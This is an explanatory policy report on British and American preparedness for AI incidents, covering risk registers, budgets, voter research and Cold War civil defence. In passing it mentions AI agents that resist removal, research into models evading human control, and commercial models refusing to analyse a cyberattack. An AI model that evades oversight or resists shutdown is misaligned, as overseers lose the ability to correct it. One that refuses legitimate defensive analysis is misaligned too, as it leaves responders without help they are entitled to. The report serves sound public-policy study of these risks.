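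In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would cover loss of control. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, didn't say whether it would, but replied on 25 February that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI Risk Register, which included loss-of-control scenarios, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page on a website that republishes ministers' written answers. Those scenarios may have been good, but Jarvis gave no indication that the health ministry or the Treasury had accepted them, and one department's register doesn't bind the others. They were draft assumptions, and again there was no approved plan.

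A companion question asked the science department what mechanisms coordinated preparedness for loss of control across government. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister there, answered on 5 March. He described research by the AI Security Institute, the government's own body for testing advanced AI, into whether models could evade human control, and the Alignment Project, which distributes up to £27 million for research into keeping AI systems to their intended goals. As Parallel Parliament records the answer, he named no coordinating mechanism. A minister can leave things out of a short reply, so this doesn't prove that none existed, though it would have been natural to mention one. In a further answer the same day, Narayan said the government was preparing for emerging AI risks, including the possibility of very rapid progress. The answers contained no assumptions and no plan.

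In July the UK government came closer by addressing computer failures in general. It added an acute risk called "digital resilience failure" to the 2026 register, based on lessons from the worldwide outage of July 2024, and two more that concern data infrastructure. They were among seven new risks, according to Defence Online (2026). The guide to the register still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk. Like other acute risks, the three new acute risks come with a worst-case scenario and a score, so they are approved assumptions of a kind and could plausibly cover hospitals that lose an AI service after a faulty update. They would be much less help with AI agents that resist removal. Risk assessments also don't assign tasks or funding, as a plan would.

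On 12 October, the government announced that the National Cyber Security Centre, which leads Britain's defence against cyberattacks, and the AI Security Institute were looking at how incidents involving AI agents "should be responded to". The Cabinet Office warned that a major one could spread "quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are designed to handle, and that responding would take new expertise and capabilities. Officials would also look at how organisations could identify and report near misses. This was the first of the British steps to focus on the response, and the work might lead to an approved plan. The warning is the beginning of a planning assumption, but it gives no figures, so a hospital still couldn't tell whether it had six hours or ten minutes.

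The most recent step came on 30 November, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Its purpose is to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely. A Cabinet committee can take decisions that bind every minister, so Britain now has a body that could approve assumptions, name a lead department and settle a dispute over forecasts, although creating the committee did none of those things. The same statement promised a rapid review of all departments' cyber defences and a National Cyber Action Plan, due on 9 December. Both cover a wider range of threats than AI incidents.

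Earlier that month the National Cyber Security Centre had said that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). That warning gives planners a period, the same one the register uses for malicious risks, but not the number of hospitals or power stations they should assume are out of action.

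### Disagreement among experts

The best testimony on why approval stalls comes from the three witnesses at the Lords hearing. They were speaking about resilience in general, so applying their explanations to AI is an inference, and it is safer for some causes than for others. Two of the witnesses have commercial interests in the subject. De Minckwitz works for a company that sells governments systems for managing risk and AI, and McGuinness advises businesses in crisis.

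The most obvious reason for the delay is that experts disagree. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) divides opinion on AI's trajectory into three views. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that the AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham in November that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, but added that it remained "highly uncertain". An official who has to turn such advice into a percentage might well prefer to leave AI among the chronic risks, which don't need one.

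But experts may agree on more than this suggests. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, experts gave estimates, saw what the others said and could then revise their own. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, they put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more if current trends continue. They counted harm as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion.

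On the British scale, a 10% chance over five years scores 4 out of 5 for likelihood, the same as the pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen. The comparison somewhat overstates the risk to Britain, because the study's thresholds aren't limited to harm there. If Britain bore 3% of a $100 billion loss, roughly its share of the world economy, the cost would be a little over £2 billion, which is one band below the top and still serious enough for the register. The larger difficulty is that planners need a specific scenario, because a hospital can't work out how long its systems will be down from a kind of risk and an agreed probability of harm.

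Ministers can also act on uncertain advice. Burnham announced his committee the same day he read the institute's doubts aloud to members of parliament, and the register has long included threats that nobody can forecast well. Disagreement probably makes it hard for officials to choose the figures, but it doesn't explain why they haven't published provisional ones with a low confidence rating, which the British system allows. The inference that disagreement contributes to the delay is therefore fairly weak.

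### Fear of alarming the public

Former officials have documented the fear of alarming people, at least for emergency planning in general. McGuinness summed up the government's reticence as "We must not spook the public". Even Oliver Letwin, a senior minister who pushed hard for resilience, found it difficult to get the government to issue the kind of household advice that Sweden gives. De Minckwitz, who helped launch the national alert system and a website on preparing for emergencies, told the National Resilience Committee that the internal battles over talking about them at all were "intense".

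Recent evidence on AI suggests the opposite. In October Narayan said publicly that a major cyberattack on the UK, similar to a recent breach of Australian health systems, was "likely, if not inevitable" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Less than two months later he advised people to open a second bank account in case of such attacks (The Week, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). Many people were already worried. The National's *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair* (2026) reported a YouGov poll in which one in three people in the UK put AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, up from 15% a year earlier.

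Fear of a public reaction could explain why a government gives households no advice about AI, but it does not explain well why hospitals and ministries have no agreed figures among themselves. The full risk assessment behind the register is classified, so ministers can approve assumptions without making them public.

Reluctance to concede a risk that official policy denies doesn't explain the delay in Britain very well, since Narayan told parliament in March that many experts take loss of control seriously. It would have been more awkward to admit that existing arrangements might not be enough. In February, Jarvis answered by pointing to the registers the government already had. By November, Burnham was acknowledging that the existing approach might not always be sufficient as AI advances, Cyprus Mail reported. Reluctance to say so may have slowed approval in between, but that too is an inference.

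### Divided ownership

By the end of 2026, British work on AI risk was spread over many bodies. The Cabinet Office runs the system behind the national register. The science department had the AI Risk Register until Burnham abolished the department in July. The AI Security Institute tests models, and the National Cyber Security Centre deals with attacks on computer systems. The prime minister also has an AI Taskforce and now the Cabinet committee. The taskforce was created to put AI at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Four public bodies issued the October announcement together.

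Neville-Jones found it odd that the science department, whose main job was to promote science and innovation, was also designing cyber regulation and would have to deal with other departments' security. She would have given that task to the Cabinet Office. De Minckwitz said that once a risk has a lead department, others may conclude that they needn't worry about its effects on them. The health ministry could make that mistake if it regarded AI agents as a matter for technologists.

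Neville-Jones also described a warning that no one was clearly responsible for acting on. MI5, the domestic security service, once told the prime minister that terrorism was likely to increase, and nothing happened, partly because government had no easy machinery for dealing with it. Ministers built that machinery later.

McGuinness defended divided responsibility, arguing that a single central body might be able to handle only one crisis at a time. Departments would still hold the legal powers even if such a body existed. The lead-department model has also produced assumptions for floods and pandemics, so dividing the work doesn't by itself prevent approval. AI differs because it is unclear which department leads. The witnesses documented the general problem, and the public record shows the fragmentation. The conclusion that fragmentation has delayed an AI plan is a short inference from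 that evidence, and it is the best supported of the commonly proposed causes.

### Secrecy

Companies that run essential services have to plan from what the government tells them. Energy companies told the Lords committee that their limited access to classified threat information made it harder to invest and plan for the long term. Neville-Jones called the habit of withholding information a serious failing of British government generally. If hospitals can't see the loss-of-control scenarios in a departmental register, they can't object that the scenarios are unrealistic or work out how many staff they would need.

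Yet she and McGuinness both doubted that secrecy is as paralysing as people claim. Government analysts can rework secret intelligence so that many more people may read it. McGuinness thought that only a small portion of the useful information needs close protection. In his experience, a secret fact very rarely tells companies exactly what to prepare for, though they often imagine one would.

There is thus better evidence that secrecy makes a plan harder to use than that it keeps a plan from being approved. Secrecy also limits what outsiders can conclude. The UK government says it doesn't publish or individually list some highly sensitive matters in the register, so ministers might have approved figures for an AI incident in the classified assessment. A complete secret plan is unlikely, though, because the October announcement shows that officials were still working out how to respond to incidents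 involving agents.

### Turnover of ministers and the growth agenda

Governments also lose time when the people in charge change. *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Burnham scrapped the science department and gave Narayan a Cabinet seat within days of becoming prime minister in July 2026. The government then had to reassign the department's duties, including its AI Risk Register. Burnham also had much to learn about AI. The Financial Times, as quoted in The Week, judged that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office. He later told members of parliament that he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet and was extremely relieved that he had.

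The turnover is well documented, but its effect on planning is not. The ministers who knew the subject mostly stayed. Narayan answered the questions in March and announced the new work in October. *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair* (Saran, 2026) reports that Vallance stepped down as science minister and came back the same month to chair the AI Taskforce, which draws on the taskforce Britain set up for Covid-19. The government took more visible steps in the four months after the change than in the five months before it. The upheaval may have delayed planning by some weeks in the summer, but it can't explain the answers given in February and March, before it happened.

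Economic policy is a more lasting source of tension. In January 2026 the government set a goal for Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. Liz Kendall, then the science secretary, repeated it in June (Kendall, 2026, *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*). Her department also kept the AI Risk Register, so she was responsible both for spreading AI quickly and for listing the ways it could go wrong. Jarvis ended his answer about loss of control by promising to maximise AI's potential for growth. The new Cabinet committee has inherited the aims of spreading AI quickly and identifying its risks.

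These statements do not show that ministers neglected planning to avoid discouraging investors. Kendall called trust in AI critical to its adoption, and a hospital may be more willing to rely on an AI service if it knows how to manage without one. Whether preparedness conflicts with growth depends on the measure. A power to shut down a company's model could deter investment, but a store of paper forms would not. If growth policy has delayed any preparations, it is more likely to have delayed the legal powers than the arrangements for staff to work without AI.

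### When nothing forces a decision

De Minckwitz told the National Resilience Committee that ministers decide when deciding is easier than not deciding, and that a minister can always note a risk and move on. If the emergency never comes, nobody can prove that the preparations prevented anything. Resilience also often gets less priority than whatever crisis is happening that week. He proposed measuring how prepared each department is, so that ministers have to answer for the lack of progress.

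The events of late November fit this account fairly well. A cyberattack forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline, and Burnham said its speed and nature indicated the use of AI. The AI Security Institute's letter arrived the same weekend, and Burnham announced the committee on the Monday. Tom Ough wrote on the website UnHerd that it had taken the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

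Because the two arrived together, however, nobody can say whether he would have acted on the letter alone. He might have, because its message was stark. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute told him there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. The work announced in October also began before the attack on the ministry, so government can start preparing without a domestic emergency. Moving from preparatory work to a decision with costs seems harder.

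The witnesses disagreed about whether new ministerial posts and committees would help with that step. De Minckwitz wanted a named resilience minister and regular meetings with the Treasury present, because a committee brings a secretariat and a programme of work. McGuinness replied that junior ministers can't get the system to act without senior backing, and that extra committees look good on a chart but people stop using them for real business. Burnham's committee has senior backing because he chairs it as prime minister. It could still fall out of real use, because a prime minister has many demands on his time and the committee is also responsible for the opportunities AI offers.

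### The case against approving early

McGuinness's evidence also contains an argument against ministers approving anything soon, or at least against approving a scenario specific to AI. He said that if a government describes a particular threat to a business, its managers look at the details and decide that it probably won't happen to them, but if the government tells them to keep their service running whatever happens, they think about how to do it. This favours an all-hazards plan.

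An early scenario can also be wrong. Before Covid-19, British planners had based their worst-case pandemic scenario on influenza. This risk is an argument for investing instead in flexible capacity, such as trained reserves and expert teams that can deal with many emergencies.

Neville-Jones disagreed, saying that people need a reason to act. A more practical problem is that flexible capacity costs money, and somebody still has to decide how much to buy. McGuinness's approach therefore changes what ministers have to approve but doesn't remove the need for approval.

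Ministers can approve assumptions about an incident's effects more easily than assumptions about its cause. They could decide now that every hospital must be able to work for three days without its computers, and they wouldn't have to take a view on whether AI will soon escape human control. They could start from the digital failure risk in the 2026 register. They could also name the official who may ask a company to halt a model, because someone will have to do that whether the cause is one agent or a thousand.

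The remaining assumptions, such as how much warning to expect and whether a halt would work, do depend on how AI develops. They could expire, perhaps six months after approval, so that nobody keeps using them just because a minister once signed them. Hospitals can't retrain their staff twice a year, so long-term spending should be based on the assumptions about lost services. The short-lived assumptions should guide things that officials can change in an afternoon, such as a duty officer's instructions.

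## Paying for preparedness before an incident

Once ministers have approved the assumptions, officials can draw up a budget. Most of the money goes on people and equipment that have to be in place before an incident, because a government can't recruit engineers or install a secure telephone network in the six hours before hospitals lose their systems.

### What the money buys

Specialist staff are likely to be the largest cost. They read an AI company's logs, judge whether a reported escape is real and work out what a shutdown would break. They are hard to hire because a government has to compete for them with the companies it wants to monitor. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise in advanced AI and that the US government is trying to catch up.

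Somebody must also be on duty when a warning arrives, even at a weekend. The attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday and ended on a Monday. A full-time employee works about 1,600 of the year's 8,760 hours after leave, sickness and training, so staffing one desk around the clock takes between five and six people, and staffing two takes 11.

Secure communications let officials reach ministers, hospitals and AI companies when the normal networks are down or when an AI system may be reading them. Backup systems include computers on which the government can run its own vetted model, since commercial models may refuse to analyse an attack, as they did for Hugging Face. Exercises mostly require staff time. A two-day exercise for 200 people takes 400 working days, plus the months a small team spends writing it.

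An invented annual budget for a small British unit might look like this:

| Item | Basis | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist staff | 25 people at £160,000 each, including overheads | £4 million |
| Watch desk | 11 people at about £90,000 each | £1 million |
| Secure communications | Equipment and support for 60 organisations | £1 million |
| Backup systems | Computers, software and testing | £3 million |
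| Exercises | One large and four small | £1 million |
| **Total** | | **£10 million** |

The total leaves out what hospitals and banks would spend on their own preparations. Nearly all of the total recurs every year, because staff leave, contacts change jobs and a vetted model is soon out of date. A watch desk stops working on the day its funding ends, unlike a flood wall, which still works after the government neglects it for two years.

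### Why budgets work against it

The US Congress normally grants money for salaries and running costs one year at a time, which the House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) calls the standard across the federal government. The Transportation Security Administration has been an exception, with two years to spend its money for running costs. The committee would keep the longer period for only $250 million of the agency's $10.4 billion, and wants the agency to propose a narrower exception in future. An AI unit that requested five years of salaries would be asking for more than the committee wants to allow an agency with a long-standing exception.

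Sometimes Congress fails to agree on even one year of funding. The Department of Homeland Security, which contains both the cybersecurity agency CISA and the emergency agency FEMA, was shut down for 122 days, a third of the 2026 budget year. According to the House Appropriations Committee, employees worked without pay and major projects were delayed. Such a shutdown gives specialists an obvious reason to accept offers from AI companies.

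Preparedness is also hard to fund because the benefits often go to a different department from the one that pays. Suppose the technology ministry spends £10 million on the unit above and hospitals avoid £15 million of losses as a result. The government as a whole is £5 million better off, but the technology minister has £10 million less for everything else, while the health minister pays nothing. Neither has much reason to volunteer the money, so the proposal depends on the finance ministry or the prime minister looking at both budgets together.

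A successful preparedness unit is also at a disadvantage in the next budget, because its cost is known but nobody can prove what losses it prevented. So little went wrong after the year 2000 computer repairs that some people concluded the repairs had been unnecessary.

### How voters respond to disaster spending

These pressures would matter less if voters rewarded politicians for preparing. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters do. They combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 counties with records of disaster damage and federal disaster spending. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control.

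They added up both kinds of spending per person in each county over the three years before an election, then looked at how the president's party did there. The method compares each county with itself in other years, so that permanent differences between counties don't distort the result, and it removes nationwide swings. It also accounts for disaster damage and the party's vote share in the previous election.

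Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending, but preparedness spending had no measurable effect on their votes. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Only relief paid directly to individuals won votes, not spending on shared needs such as clearing debris. Relief paid in the year before the election had much the same effect as relief spread over three years, so short memories don't seem to explain the pattern.

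Federal spending followed the same pattern, averaging $3.05 billion a year for relief and $195 million for preparedness between 1985 and 2004, in 2008 prices.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a 1% rise in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the reduction was worth about $49.4 million. The extra spending cost $6.7 million, so each dollar prevented $7.37 in damage. Flood works keep preventing damage after the first four years, and including those later benefits raises the total to about $15 for each dollar, assuming 4% annual interest and that the works lose 6% of their value each year.

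Promising a finance ministry £15 for every pound spent on AI preparedness would be a mistake. The estimate is an average for disaster preparedness, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next project would probably return less, since governments tend to do the most urgent ones first. They could calculate it because disasters are common (in 95% of their observations, a county had suffered at least one damaging event in the previous three years), whereas nobody has a comparable record for AI incidents.

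When the study looked separately at spending meant to improve the response to a disaster, such as training for emergency workers and contingency planning, it found no clear reduction in damage. The benefit seemed to come from other preparedness spending, which includes flood control and similar works. This is a problem for advocates of AI preparedness, because the invented AI unit consists almost entirely of spending to improve response. Such spending may still be valuable, since the study counted damage to property and crops, and a trained responder may save lives without saving a building. But the study's $15 estimate mainly reflects works that prevent damage. The closest equivalent for AI would be hospital systems that keep working without the model.

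### What voters want when they are told

Later research suggests that voters do care about preparedness. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% said that government should put preventing disasters ahead of relief, and 20% chose relief. Most people favoured prevention even in groups that might be expected to object, such as those with little trust in government.

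Respondents also judged imaginary governors seeking re-election, after being told that any extra spending had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. A governor who increased spending on prevention gained 3.3 times as much support as one who increased spending on relief.

People can give survey answers that make them look good, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 general-election referendums, held between 1990 and 2022, in which state legislatures asked voters to approve disaster preparedness measures. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all general-election referendums put forward by state legislatures over a similar period. The sample is small, and supporters may have timed some of the votes to follow a disaster. The surveys did not use random samples, and they covered weather and disease rather than AI.

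The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Healy and Malhotra measured how people voted, while Gilens and colleagues measured what people wanted after hearing what each governor had spent. Real voters seldom hear about a new drainage channel, but they see relief payments on the news or in their bank accounts. Officials may also misjudge voters. Legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*.

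A minister may get some credit for preparing if people know about it. In the late 1990s, an American programme gave 57 communities highly visible grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters. Healy and Malhotra found that at the next election the president's party did 1.9% better in those communities than elsewhere, though they call the evidence only suggestive. A British government that classifies its assumptions about AI and avoids the subject for fear of alarming people gives up any such credit.

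Public interest also fades quickly after a disaster. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairing the flood defences as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there ranked it first. The questions differed a little, but that can't explain much of such a large fall. California acted while interest was high. Experts had called its levees a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, before Katrina, and in 2006 voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control. An AI unit with a costed plan ready would be more likely to get its money in the months after an incident than one still working out how many people it needed.

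### What the responsible bodies have

It is easy to confuse three kinds of budget figure. A request is what a president or ministry asks for, an appropriation is what the legislature permits, and spending is what the agency then pays out. The recent history of CISA, which would help to handle an AI-driven attack on US infrastructure, shows how far the first two can differ:

| Budget year | Stage | CISA funding |
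|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Enacted | About $2.9 billion |
| 2026 | President's request | About $2.4 billion |
| 2026 | House subcommittee | $2.7 billion |
| 2026 | Bill agreed in Congress | $2.6 billion |
| 2027 | House committee's bill | $2.35 billion |

MeriTalk reported that the president requested a $495 million cut for 2026 and that the subcommittee proposed a smaller one. Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026) gives the agreed figure. The 2027 figure is further from becoming available funding. The House Appropriations Committee approved the bill by 34 votes to 27 on 11 June, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Homeland Security Appropriations Act* (2026), but a committee vote doesn't fund an agency.

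None of these sums measures what CISA actually spent. CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut* reports that Republicans said their 2027 bill would also move $100 million from past appropriations to the agency's core work. That implies some money Congress had approved in earlier years was still unspent.

Staffing figures need the same care. The 2026 agreement included $20 million to fill critical posts, split evenly between five programmes, and the 2027 bill has $31 million for a similar purpose. At an assumed $200,000 a post, the $20 million would pay for 100 people. But Federal News Network also reports steep cuts to CISA's workforce, so new recruits may only replace some of those who left, and they will have to learn the job.

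According to Nextgov's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026), Congress's bill would require CISA to keep the workforce its budget pays for and not cut staff so far that it can no longer do its legal duties. Lawmakers would have little reason to require this if funded posts were always filled. The House Appropriations Committee argues that the cuts remove work outside CISA's legal mission. If so, they might do little harm to emergency response.

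FEMA's funding shows how the budget favours relief. The 2027 bill provides $28.4 billion for major disaster response and recovery, about 12 times what it gives CISA, and this money comes on top of the bill's normal spending limit of $64.9 billion. CISA has to compete with border agents and the Coast Guard for money under that limit, while disaster relief doesn't. A government could also fund some preparedness outside the normal limit, although agencies would then try to describe their programmes as preparedness.

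Emergency response isn't the main work of the two bodies that know the most about AI. One of them, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, evaluates advanced models. CNAS wants it to become the lead agency for AI risks and urges the government to fund it "sufficiently" for the role. Budget officials would need to know how many posts and hours of cover that means.

In Britain, the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has up to £27 million, which funds research but not staff to answer warnings at night. A more useful measure of preparedness would be how many of the institute's staff are available for an emergency, and whether anyone else would do their testing work in the meantime.

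### The expected-value sum

Officials can also use the expected-cost calculation from the hospital example to set an upper limit on a whole budget. Suppose a serious AI incident has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would cost Britain £20 billion, and good preparation would reduce that loss by 10%, or £2 billion. The expected saving is 1% of £2 billion, or £20 million a year, so on these figures the government could justify spending up to that amount each year.

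The result depends heavily on the probability:

| Chance in any year | Chance over five years | Spending justified each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | £2 million |
| 1% | 4.9% | £20 million |
| 10% | 41% | £200 million |

The hypothetical unit costs £10 million a year. An official who accepts the figures in the first row would reject it as five times too expensive, while one who accepts those in the last row would think it too small. Both would have done the arithmetic correctly, and a few years without an incident would not show who was right.

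Officials can still use this calculation to narrow their disagreement. With a loss of £20 billion and a 10% reduction, the unit pays for itself if the annual chance of an incident is above 0.5%. Officials then only have to agree on whether the chance is above 0.5%, which is easier than agreeing on a number. They should also question the 10%. If the costs of a ten-day outage build up evenly, a 10% reduction means ending it one day sooner, and the unit's supporters should be able to explain how the unit would do that. If it could save only half a day, the benefit at a 1% chance would fall to £10 million, which is what the unit costs.

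Some people would pay more than the expected loss justifies, for the same reason that households insure against fire even though insurers make a profit. Losing £20 billion in one week does more harm than losing the same amount over a century, and the figure may leave out deaths. But a national government can spread a loss much better than a household. Twenty billion pounds is about £300 for each person in Britain, and the government could borrow it. The insurance argument is therefore stronger for a disaster that kills many people or cripples the state than for one that mainly costs money.

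### The finance ministry's case

A finance ministry could accept all of this and still refuse, because departments might also show that spending on other risks was worthwhile. If they asked for £20 million a year for each of the 87 risks in the British register, the bill would be £1.74 billion a year.

The ministry would therefore want to know which proposal saves the most per pound spent. At a 1% chance of an incident, the AI unit costs £10 million and saves an expected £20 million, or £2 per pound. Flood defences would be the better purchase if they returned even a third of the $15 per dollar that Healy and Malhotra estimated.

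The Treasury can also argue that shared capacity buys more than a unit for AI alone. Suppose £10 million would instead pay for a general team that was only half as good as the specialists at handling AI incidents, but could handle four other emergencies just as well as it handled AI incidents. If all five emergencies were equally likely and costly, the team would save £10 million a year on each, or £50 million in total, compared with £20 million for the specialists. The Cabinet Office reports that in 2026 officials assessed 23 national response capabilities against the common planning assumptions, so the Treasury can fairly ask which of those an AI incident would use before paying for another.

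The ministry might also ask why taxpayers should pay when AI companies create much of the risk. Fees already cover $6.2 billion of the US homeland security bill, and a levy on AI developers might protect the unit from some of the annual budget disputes. The levy would need a legal basis. In the same report, the House Appropriations Committee objected that the airport screening agency had begun, without legal authority, to charge a fee to passengers who lacked identification. A unit funded by AI companies might also hesitate to order one of them to switch off a profitable model.

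The case for sharing is strong for the watch desk, the secure communications and most of the exercises, which make up £3 million of the invented budget. It is weaker for the specialists. A general team is always in demand. In the year to June 2026, the British government's crisis teams dealt with storms, record heat, terrorist attacks, a meningitis outbreak in Kent and the effects of war in the Middle East. That work helps justify their cost better than an idle AI unit could, but it also means they may be busy when an AI company calls. A sensible compromise would put AI specialists inside the shared team and reserve a few of their posts for AI work, so that managers could not move those people to flood duty for the winter.

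## What nuclear civil defence programmes show

During the Cold War, the US and British governments planned for a nuclear attack that might never come and whose likelihood nobody could calculate. Civil defence was the part of this planning meant to protect civilians, through shelters, evacuation, food stores and warning systems. *American Civil Defense 1945* (Blanchard, 1985) and *Our Missing Shield* (Yoshpe, 1981) cover most of the US story. Both are histories written for FEMA, which took over the American programme in 1979. Both also favour civil defence, so their budget figures are more reliable than their views on how many lives it could have saved.

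### The first requests to Congress

American planning began with the wrong assumption that the Soviet Union could not produce an atomic bomb before 1953. A commission told President Truman this in January 1948, but the Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949. The Korean War began in June 1950, and Truman created the Federal Civil Defense Administration that December.

In March 1951 the new agency asked Congress for $403 million, including $250 million to find, improve and build shelters in likely target cities. It got $31.75 million and no shelter programme. By then the war in Korea had begun to stabilise, and leading members of the appropriations committees thought states and cities should be responsible for shelters. But Blanchard also blames the agency, which couldn't explain its figures. One official told the House committee that $250 million had seemed a good first start, and nobody could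 say exactly what it would buy or how many lives it would save. The agency's head, Millard Caldwell, had also guessed that complete protection would cost $300 billion. He didn't plan to ask for that much, but opponents used his guess to argue that spending a few million was pointless.

Truman had endorsed the assumption behind these requests in a letter to Congress in June 1951. He wrote that the country must act on the assumption that the Soviet Union had atomic bombs and planes that could drop them on American cities (Truman Library, 1951). The letter described the threat but gave no figures for bombs, cities or casualties. A hospital would be in a similar position if it were told that its AI service might fail, but not that it should find 480 clerks.

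The agency asked for the same $250 million for shelters in each of the next two years, and Congress refused each time. Truman called the second year's grant "tragically insufficient" in a statement also held by the Truman Library (1951), but he didn't make a political issue of the cuts. Yoshpe's figures show that later presidents got a larger share of what they asked for, though they usually asked for much less:

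| Budget year | President | Requested ($ million) | Granted ($ million) | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Truman | 403 | 32 | 8% |
| 1952 | Truman | 535 | 75 | 14% |
| 1953 | Truman | 600 | 43 | 7% |
| 1956 | Eisenhower | 75 | 69 | 91% |
| 1958 | Eisenhower | 130 | 39 | 30% |
| 1962 (extra request) | Kennedy | 208 | 208 | 100% |
| 1963 | Kennedy | 695 | 113 | 16% |
| 1965 | Johnson | 358 | 105 | 29% |
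| 1972 | Nixon | 78 | 78 | 100% |

In September 1951 Caldwell told senators to support civil defence if it was necessary and abandon it if it wasn't. They did neither, and the programme continued for decades with too little money to carry out its plans.

### How the hydrogen bomb overturned the plans

The early shelter plans assumed atomic bombs. Hydrogen bombs were far more powerful, and after the Soviet Union tested one in 1953, Caldwell's successor, Val Peterson, concluded that cities were doomed in an attack and replaced shelters with evacuation. In March 1954, an American test called Bravo showed that a single bomb could spread lethal radioactive dust, known as fallout, over thousands of square miles. Families who had escaped the blast might drive into the fallout, so they would still need shelters.

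Evacuation nevertheless remained the basic policy through 1954 and 1955. One plan was for evacuees to shelter in tarpaper-covered trenches along the highways.

The budget cycle was one cause of such delays. A status report to the National Security Council, which advises the president, lists the assumptions that the agency used throughout 1953 and for its 1954 budget. The agency assumed that aircraft would attack during working hours, mainly with atomic weapons. According to the report, these assumptions did not reflect developments in the Soviet nuclear programme in late 1953.

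Secrecy was another cause. According to Yoshpe, the agency knew about the drastic effects of fallout by mid-1954 but wasn't free to say publicly that its plans were changing. The government released the details only in February 1955, almost a year after the test. Peterson told a congressional committee that the law gave states and cities the main responsibility for civil defence, yet he had been unable to tell them the extent of the problem. Mayors planning evacuations in late 1954 were therefore relying on an assumption that federal officials knew was wrong.

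The civil defence agency didn't control the official estimate of the attack either. A special subcommittee of the National Security Council assessed how much damage the Soviet Union could do up to July 1955. The subcommittee's report, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs, Volume II*, says that nobody had sent it to the member agencies for review. The representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, neither agreed nor disagreed with the report's summary, so civil defence planners depended on an estimate that the military had not endorsed.

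### The Gaither committee's $25 billion

By 1957 the agency wanted shelters again and proposed a $32 billion system. President Eisenhower asked the Gaither committee to study the idea. The committee recommended spending $25 billion on fallout shelters, which it said would prevent nearly half the casualties in a nuclear war. Gwertzman's *1957 Study Released by U.S*, a newspaper report on the study's release 15 years later, says the money was to be spent over five years, alongside $19 billion for weapons.

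Eisenhower disliked the proposal because he wanted a balanced budget and was trying to ease tensions with the Soviet Union, but he didn't reject it outright. In January 1958 Leo Hoegh, Peterson's successor, argued for a $22.5 billion programme before the National Security Council. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council* records that he compared the cost with the $40 billion the country spent on military protection every year. Eisenhower then accepted fallout shelters as a concept, on condition that nothing be done until the council had considered a report on how to carry it out. The council took up that report in March, together with proposals for more studies, and a later meeting considered three of those, according to the State Department's *Briefing note for the 372d NSC meeting*.

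The Gaither proposal for shelters, which would have cost about $5 billion a year, did not lead to a construction programme. Eisenhower had approved the assumption that fallout was a danger worth sheltering from, but he hadn't approved the resources to act on it. His administration merged the civil defence agency with another one and issued a National Plan instead, which told states and cities to create a shelter system with federal advice. Congress granted $43 million for all of civil defence in the 1959 budget year.

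### Kennedy's shelters and an unsigned note

President Kennedy had more success, partly because he asked for something cheaper. In May 1961 he described civil defence as insurance against an irrational attack or an accidental war, and that summer the Berlin crisis made war seem closer. Congress granted all of the extra $207.6 million he requested. Officials searched existing buildings for spaces that would keep out fallout, rather than building new shelters, then marked and stocked them. By November 1963 they had found 110 million spaces. Some 70 million were ready for use with the owners' agreement, and officials had stocked 14 million of those. This is the clearest American case of a programme that had a specific assumption, presidential approval and money together, and it produced results within about two years.

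Kennedy next wanted to pay hospitals, schools and similar bodies to include shelters in their buildings. Most of his $695 million request for 1963 needed a new law, and Congress delayed the hearings. Public concern had already fallen almost to where it was before the Berlin crisis. It rose again in October 1962, when Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. The House of Representatives passed the shelter bill in September 1963.

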